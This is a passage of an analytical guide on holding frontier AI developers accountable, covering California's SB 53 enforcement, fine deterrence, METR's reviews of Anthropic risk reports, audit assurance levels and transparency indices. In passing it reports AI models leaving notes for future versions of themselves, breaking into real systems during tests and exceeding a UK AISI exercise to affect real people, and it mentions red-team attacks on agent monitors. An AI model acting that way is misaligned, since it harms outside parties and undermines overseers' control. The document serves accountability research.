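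The Hugging Face attack brought a much stronger response. On 4 August, several states sent OpenAI a letter demanding records, including all material on any model that had left notes for future versions of itself and any internal recommendation for more safeguards during testing (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation the same month. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He also said that his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

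The subpoena announcement refers to California laws in general, so any case may rest on something other than SB 53. In a statement that Duball quotes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Bonta argues that developers have a legal responsibility to make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, even during testing. That would be a duty about conduct, and a court might enforce it even though nobody had to report the attack.

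OpenAI disclosed more during the investigation, saying on 30 September that it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. The timing suggests that legal pressure may have helped, but OpenAI also had to worry about the organisations' own lawyers and journalists, who had already reported several of the incidents. Without internal documents, an assessor cannot conclude that the attorney general prompted the notices.

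The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened its own inquiry in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

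The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It obtains an order or a settlement, and the company faces heavy fines if it later violates the terms. In 2019, Meta paid $5 billion, about a month of its sales at the time, over violations of a privacy order it had agreed to in 2012. If the current inquiry ends in an order about safety claims, that order could constrain a developer more than the original law did.

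On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally over ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. The allegations concern harm to ChatGPT's users more than catastrophic risk. But the suit relies on general laws against deception and negligence, which long predate any frontier AI law and which no AI company helped to write.

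An assessor can track enforcement by searching attorneys general's press releases and court dockets. Listed companies, which have included Anthropic since November 2026, must also disclose important legal proceedings to investors. OpenAI has no such duty while it remains private. Silence from the Office of Emergency Services is harder to interpret, because it might mean that there have been no reportable incidents or that developers have not reported them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

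### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker popularised a simple way to think about penalties in the 1960s. Suppose that breaking a rule is worth G to a company, that the fine is F, and that the company has a probability p of having to pay it. A company that cares only about money, and only about this one decision, will obey the rule if

pF > G.

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $75,000 a minute, so the maximum SB 53 fine of $1 million is about 13 minutes of sales. At the same rate its annual turnover would be $40 billion, and a fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of sales. (The AI Act uses the previous year's turnover, so the actual maximum would be lower for a company that is growing fast.)

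Suppose a company with OpenAI's revenue could release a model a week earlier by skipping a test that its framework requires, and that this is worth $40 million, an invented figure equal to about 5% of a week's sales. The last column gives G divided by F, which is how likely the company must be to pay the fine for it to be a deterrent.

| Penalty | Fine | Time to earn it | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
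| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 13 minutes | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 40 minutes | Impossible |
| SB 53 before amendment, one violation | $10 million | 2.2 hours | Impossible |
| SB 53, if each of 90 days is a violation | $90 million | 20 hours | 44% |
| AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 11 days | 3.3% |

The company would come out $39 million ahead from a single violation of SB 53, even if it were certain to pay the penalty. Restoring the original $10 million maximum penalty would still leave it ahead.

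The probability is usually well below 100%, because several things have to happen before a company pays a fine. If there is a 50% chance that somebody discovers the violation, a 20% chance that the attorney general then sues, and a 50% chance that the state wins, p is only 5%. The expected fine under SB 53 is $50,000, which a company of this size earns in about 40 seconds. Under the AI Act it is $60 million, which is enough to deter. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of it, the expected fine would be $6 million, and skipping the test would again be profitable.

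Publishing a framework or sending a quarterly summary costs a large company very little, so even a small chance of a $1 million fine under SB 53 may be enough to make it do so. The law is weakest when compliance is expensive, such as when following the framework would delay a profitable model or an incident report would embarrass the company just before a share sale. A binding constraint has to work in those cases, so a complete set of published documents is poor evidence that the law imposes one.

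### What the formula leaves out

**Repeated violations.** SB 53 sets the penalty "per violation" but does not define how to count violations. If a court counted each day that a non-compliant model stayed on the market, the fine could reach tens of millions of dollars, as in the table. The total in the Florida suit also depends on the count. The suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports, so 100,000 violations could bring a penalty of up to $1 billion. Until a court rules on how to count violations under SB 53, an assessor should calculate both a low and a high figure.

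Customers and investors may punish a company much more than the state does. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated in 2008 that American companies caught falsifying their accounts lost 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But in earlier work with John Lott and Eric Wehrly, Karpoff found that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost little beyond the legal costs, probably because false accounts hurt the people who do business with the company, while pollution mostly hurts strangers. A developer would probably suffer commercially for misleading its own customers about security, but might not for putting the general public at risk.

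**Liability for false statements.** Publishing a safety framework exposes a company to liability for false statements. Under SB 53, the penalty for a materially false statement is at most $1 million, but liability under consumer protection and securities law can be far larger. If Anthropic told investors that it followed its framework when it did not, and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue for their losses. These suits require investor losses, so they protect the public only when a safety failure also lowers the share price.

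Shareholders pay for a fine on the company, while the executive who decided to launch early may still receive a bonus for doing so. Florida's lawsuit against Altman personally matters for this reason, whatever its chances in court. SB 53 has no penalty for individual executives.

A regulator that can stop the sale of a product can put pressure on a developer without a large fine. The Commission's power to withdraw a model could cost a developer all of its European sales of that model for as long as the order lasts. For a large developer, the lost sales might easily exceed 3% of turnover. California has no equivalent power under SB 53.

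These additions could all make the consequences of breaking the law more serious, but none makes SB 53 a strong deterrent by itself, since the larger consequences come from customers, investors and other laws.

### Keeping one's own rules

A developer covered by SB 53 must comply with a framework that it wrote. This binds the developer less than a duty to meet somebody else's standard, because it chooses how demanding the rules are and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. Punishing broken promises can also encourage developers to promise less, since vague rules are safer for them than precise ones. If one developer promises not to release any model that scores above 20% on a certain weapons test, and another promises "appropriate safeguards", the attorney general could easily prove a violation only against the first.

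Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 asked companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depends largely on how one sentence is interpreted. OpenAI wrote that sentence, applied it to its own model and concluded that it had complied. In principle, a judge rather than management could now decide what the sentence means. But if judges defer to a company's reading of its own policy, as Edelman found that they came to defer to employers' anti-discrimination procedures, the company will still decide for itself.

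There is still a reasonable case for SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A test written into law in 2025 might have been useless by the end of 2026. Developers still choose what their frameworks promise, but the law makes those promises enforceable. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its framework risked only criticism. Now the attorney general can take it to court, and a developer that weakens its framework has to publish the new version and give a reason.

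*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), defends SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It accepts that more legislation should follow, and calls for California to get more information on serious incidents and improve its ability to verify what companies report. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now a trustee of Anthropic, and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI, which readers may want to consider when assessing the report's trust in companies. Judged as a way to gather evidence, the law did badly in its first year. The public learned of the most important incident from the two companies involved, and the state's reporting system produced nothing about it.

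The AI Act is somewhere between the two approaches. Developers write their own frameworks under the Code of Practice, but the Act itself requires them to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission could therefore decide that a company had followed its framework and still broken the law, because the framework was inadequate. California's attorney general could sue over a framework that omitted a required topic, but not over one that covered every required topic with weak rules.

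California may move towards set standards. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations came out two months later (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing both during training and before release. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

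Those powers would give California authority over decisions about training, internal use and release, which SB 53 leaves to the companies. As of early December 2026, they are only recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether any of them becomes law.

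## Judging external audits and outside testing

California may one day require independent testing of frontier models, but most outside scrutiny still happens because a developer invites it. People use "audit" for several kinds of scrutiny, so an assessor should first find out what the outsider did.

### Three kinds of examination

| | What the outsider examines | Conclusion it can support | What stays open |
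|---|---|---|---|
| **Model test** | One or more versions of a model, often shortly before release | "Our tests did not find this dangerous ability." | Abilities the testers failed to draw out, and the company's other models |
| **Report review** | The company's written argument that its models are safe enough | "The evidence does (or does not) support the company's conclusion." | Whether the evidence is complete and accurate |
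| **Compliance audit** | Records of what the company did, compared with its safety framework or a law | "The company followed this rule in this case." | Whether the rule was strict enough |

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, does a lot of this work. Its *Updates* page lists tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, along with several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It lists no audit of whether a company followed its whole safety framework. The nearest equivalents are two three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which outsiders attacked the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Such exercises are good evidence about how well a safeguard works, but weak evidence about whether the company follows its own rules.

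Even a correct audit finding can mislead if people apply it to the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it happens. Auditors may test the public model while a riskier version runs inside the company. The company may loosen a filter the week after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. And a company may protect its public service well but leave the model easy to steal.

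### The assessor's checklist

Five questions help an assessor decide how much weight an audit deserves.

- **Who chose the auditor, and who pays?** A company that picks its auditor can pick a lenient one, and can drop a harsh one. Look for shareholdings, consulting contracts and staff who move between the two organisations.
- **What access did the auditor have?** Access to the model, to internal records and to staff are separate things. Check whether the auditor could ask for more, and whether the company refused.
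- **What were the criteria?** An auditor who applies the company's own threshold can't easily conclude that the threshold is too high.
- **Who could edit or withhold the report?** A right to correct errors or remove secrets is less worrying than a right to block publication.
- **What follows a bad finding?** Someone may have to delay a release, a regulator may receive the report, or nothing may happen.

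If a company can withhold audit reports, even the favourable ones are weaker evidence. For example, if five out of ten audits go badly for the company and it blocks four of those reports, the public sees five good results out of six. That gives a false picture even if each published report is honest.

### What Enron showed about auditors and their clients

Client-funded auditors have been a problem in financial auditing for much longer. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

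In November 2001 Enron admitted it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt in December. In 2002 a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Andersen may not have been unusually lax. The law professors Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey found in 2004 that its large clients were no more likely than other big audit firms' clients to have to correct their accounts. There is mixed evidence that consulting fees corrupt auditors. In 2002 Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.

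Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies still pay for their own audits, but independent directors, rather than management, choose the auditor and set its fee. The act banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the companies they audit and required the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. The board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, and a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, not that the accounts were wrong.

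An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, provides cleaner evidence. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result. The state regulator could also close factories that broke the limit, so the audits could have consequences.

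The comparison between financial audits and AI audits fails in several places. Financial auditors have detailed accounting standards to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims about it and researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. Auditors without clear criteria are more likely to fall back on checking paperwork, the ritual that Power described.

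A listed company also faces legal and commercial consequences if its auditor refuses to approve its accounts, while no American developer needs an auditor's approval to release a model. An AI auditor has perhaps half a dozen clients, compared with Andersen's thousands, so it could lose much of its work by offending one of them.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusion, whatever that conclusion is, so an audit with a high AAL could establish that a company is dangerous.

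| Level and duration | Access the auditor needs | What it can detect | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited:** weeks to a few months | Remote use of several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, plus written statements and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Most of what the company states about itself |
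| **AAL-2, moderate:** months | Some access to the model's internal workings, safety documents, decision records, records of computing use, and interviews across departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice | That the areas it sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it |
| **AAL-3, high:** several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine any decision or question any relevant employee | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest |
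| **AAL-4, very high:** continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, and several independently chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought the two higher levels might be feasible in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They would require someone other than the company to pay for the audit at AAL-3 and above.

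The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain: $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and possibly several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. These sums are tiny beside a large developer's revenue, so price is unlikely to stop one from buying a better audit. Secrecy is a more plausible obstacle. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies and would gain from a larger market for audits.

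### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. It first had METR review one of these reports in 2025, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how both the report and the review changed during the process. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

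In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about the risk from automated AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, but an updated review that accounted for the planned changes reached the same conclusion.

The reviews of the August report came out in October and November, on different terms.

| | October review | November assessment |
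|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developer did not intend | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| **Records** | The internal version of the risk report only | The private report, test scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements |
| **Staff** | No interviews | Time with researchers between 12 August and 29 October |
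| **Use of the models** | None | None |
| **Anthropic's rights over the text** | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| **What Anthropic removed** | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, the October review falls short of AAL-1, because METR had no access to a model. The November assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length and its use of internal records and interviews, but it also lacked access to the models.

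*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their agreement could quickly go out of date, because the main reason for it will no longer hold as models become more capable.

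The review also showed that redactions can hide weaknesses as well as confidential information. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public risk report, and after reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For the November assessment, METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team thought the company's models were now improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear goals and gradable results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Benchmark scores alone suggested 1.9 times, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, a figure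 it described as subjective.

METR and Anthropic disagreed about how Anthropic had described the same trend in August. In its public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

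This small difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic also controlled the threshold and, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), had updated it since the previous report.

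Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning about how much AI R&D at Anthropic has sped up, because Anthropic redacted details that it said could help other developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could also share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and explain where its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

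The redactions would be more damaging if Anthropic had hidden that it made them. But METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement on the main point "much more than would be ideal".

### What the reviews changed

The clearest effect came from preparing for METR's review, not from its conclusions. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that their own search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no others of similar severity.

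On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR may have influenced the decision, but the company was also about to sell shares to the public and could have faced lawsuits over a misleading statement.

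As of early December, there is no public evidence that a METR review has stopped or delayed a training run, an internal use or a release at Anthropic. The reviews have changed what the company discloses and how it classifies its own progress. They provide good information to anyone able to constrain Anthropic, but so far they have done little to constrain it by themselves.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's directors, could also act on METR's findings. The August report gives the Trust the option of requesting an external review, but it had not done so at the time of the report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A review commissioned by the trustees would do better on the first question of the checklist, because management would not have chosen the auditor.

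### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. They could carry out the compliance audits that are now missing. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for the other companies.

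Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had begun to receive this access and would publish its results. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members use company hardware and offices and have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses. These terms are better than those of the October review, but an assessor should still look for redactions.

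*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority at will, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

METR depends less on the companies it examines for money than Andersen did. It is funded by donations, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. AI companies could still hurt it by withdrawing the model access and free use it needs for its work. METR has nonetheless published unwelcome findings about Anthropic several times and received more access afterwards, which is some evidence that it does not soften its conclusions to stay in favour.

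Anthropic has stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, a consulting firm that is one of Anthropic's evaluators, may not meet this standard, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's models. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it was both Enron's auditor and its consultant.

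Amodei compared his plan to bank supervision, in which regulators place staff inside large banks. These supervisors have legal powers to demand records, and a bank cannot send them away. Even so, they can become too friendly with the people they supervise. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision before the financial crisis and found its staff too deferential to the banks. METR's team works inside Anthropic without the bank supervisors' legal powers, so its influence depends on Anthropic finding it embarrassing to remove or ignore the team.

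### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, and neither depends on fees from developers. Both test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Brundage and colleagues note that the contracts under which developers grant outsiders access are rarely public, so it is often unclear who may edit or withhold the results.

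The institutes differ mainly in what their governments can do about a bad test result. AISI is not a regulator, and developers still decide whether to release a model. CAISI cannot block a release by itself either, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline. A developer therefore has more reason to fear a bad result from CAISI than from AISI, even if the tests are identical.

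AISI has shown that it will publish awkward findings. It tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off and asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI disclosed this in August, although it was partly responsible because it had deliberately given the model internet access. It no longer gives models internet access as standard practice.

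Government tests have also led to repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This shows that testers can find such flaws, but because the repairs were so quick, it is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a finding that meant months of delay.

Governments have their own conflicts of interest. Britain has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI partly to attract investment and improve public services, and the American government is a customer of several developers.

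### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have until 31 December to hire an auditor. According to Stan, each is also to announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by that date and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist.

Much else remains unclear:

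- **Scope.** The published commitments do not specify whether auditors will examine models, risk reports or compliance, or whether they will look at training and internal use. The minimum standards are internal ones, so each company may be able to set the criteria for its own audit.
- **Independence.** Each company hires its own auditor. The commitments contain no rule on shareholdings, consulting work or changing auditors.
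- **Access and publication.** The commitments do not specify what auditors may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the results.
- **Sanctions.** The accord has no stated penalty for a company that breaks its pledge. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in the autumn that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

The deadline could have little effect on companies that already work with outsiders. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and METR's team might already qualify. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. They could withdraw or redact information, but did not approve the final text. Nvidia and SpaceX did not take part, so hiring an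 auditor could be a bigger change for them.

From January, an assessor can check whether each company has named its auditor and published the terms of the contract. The most useful clause to look for is one under which bad findings go to the independent directors or a regulator without passing through management. A company that announces only the auditor's name will have met the December deadline, but outsiders will be able to answer only part of the checklist's first question.

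## Using transparency indices and company ratings

Unlike outside auditors, who may see confidential company records, the makers of transparency indices and company ratings rely mostly on what companies publish or volunteer. Anyone can therefore go back to the evidence behind a score, which makes ratings a quick way to find documents and compare companies. They are much less useful for finding out whether anyone could stop management, because companies earn most of the credit by publishing information or having a policy.

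### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers and customers adapt to many tasks. Since 2023 a team based mainly at Stanford University has scored the companies that build them on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition, from December 2025, and has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and labour that go into a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how the company distributes it and monitors its use.

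Each indicator is worth one point, so a score of 60 means that a company disclosed enough to satisfy 60 indicators. Companies earn points for disclosing information, whether or not it reflects well on them. On some indicators, a company can earn the point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming who has it.

The team produced the scores in four steps:

1. It asked 23 companies to write a report on their flagship model. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer.
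2. It compiled reports itself on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, using public sources and an AI agent that helped with the search.
3. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion.
4. It sent each company its draft scores and gave it a week to respond. Many companies corrected or added information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

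Ten companies received no score. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, and one company told the team it was too busy. A company's absence from the ranking therefore doesn't show that it is more open than the lowest-ranked companies.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each.

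The scores partly measure how much effort a company put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. To check how much of this gap came from real differences in openness, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something the team could find for itself, such as the model's terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six on these, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that wrote reports do seem to be more open, but by less than the overall scores suggest.

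No later edition had appeared by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published the same paper in a journal in 2026, so some citations make the results look newer than they are. The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both companies have since replaced these models several times.

### Why the average fell

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 (some accounts give 40, others 41). Most of the fall came from a change in which companies the team scored, so it doesn't show that AI companies became much more secretive. The 2025 paper and its predecessor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues' (2024) *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, contain enough figures to separate the effect of scoring different companies from changes in companies' transparency.

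| Companies | Mean in 2024 | Mean in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 57.9 (14 companies) | 40.7 (13 companies) |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| The five scored only in 2024 | 62.6 | |
| The four scored only in 2025 | | 21.5 |

The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points. The other 11 points, nearly two thirds of the total decline, arose because the five companies that left had averaged 62.6 and the four that replaced them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

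Even the six points do not measure growing secrecy alone. In 2025 the team kept only nine indicators unchanged, altered 36 and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making some stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports. Stanford University (2025) reminded readers of the new criteria when it announced the fall, but the published scores do not show how many of the six points those criteria explain.

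Some companies, however, disclosed less than they had before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the source of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta released a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

The average also masks large differences among the nine companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Mistral lost 37 and Meta lost 29. For an assessor interested in one company, comparing that company's answers to the same question in both years is more useful than looking at the average.

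### What the transparency index covers about governance

Wan and colleagues classify only three of the 100 indicators as accountability indicators. These cover oversight bodies, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments. Several other indicators also bear on who could block management's decisions.

| Indicator | What earns the point | What an assessor still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
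| **Oversight mechanism** | Disclosing an internal or external body that reviews the model before deployment | Whether the body can refuse, and who can dismiss its members |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Disclosing a policy | Whether the company keeps to it |
| **Government commitments** | Disclosing promises made to governments | What happens if the company breaks them |
| **Risk thresholds** | Disclosing which levels of risk would lead to more testing or stop a release | Who decides that the model has reached one |
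| **External risk evaluation** | Naming the parties hired to evaluate risks | Who could edit or withhold their findings |
| **Organisation chart** | Disclosing how the staff who build and deploy the model are organised | Who can overrule the safety staff |
| **Government use** | Naming the five largest government contracts for the model | Who inside the company could have turned them down |

Few developers earned all of these points. Seven of the 13 disclosed risk thresholds, five named their outside risk evaluators, and only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed an organisation chart. But a company could earn every point in the table even if its founder could abolish every safeguard overnight. The definition of an oversight mechanism covers internal as well as external bodies, so a committee of executives could qualify.

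IBM's score of 95 shows how different transparency and constraint can be. IBM discloses the cost of its model, its licensed data sources and the energy used in training. This information is valuable to customers and researchers, but it does not show who could overrule IBM's chief executive. IBM also has less to lose from openness than a frontier developer does. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, which is tiny by frontier standards, so it has fewer secrets worth keeping from a rival.

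### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on safety rather than openness. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety concerns plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

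The institute's staff gathered the evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains that matched their expertise. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

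| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D− | Yes |
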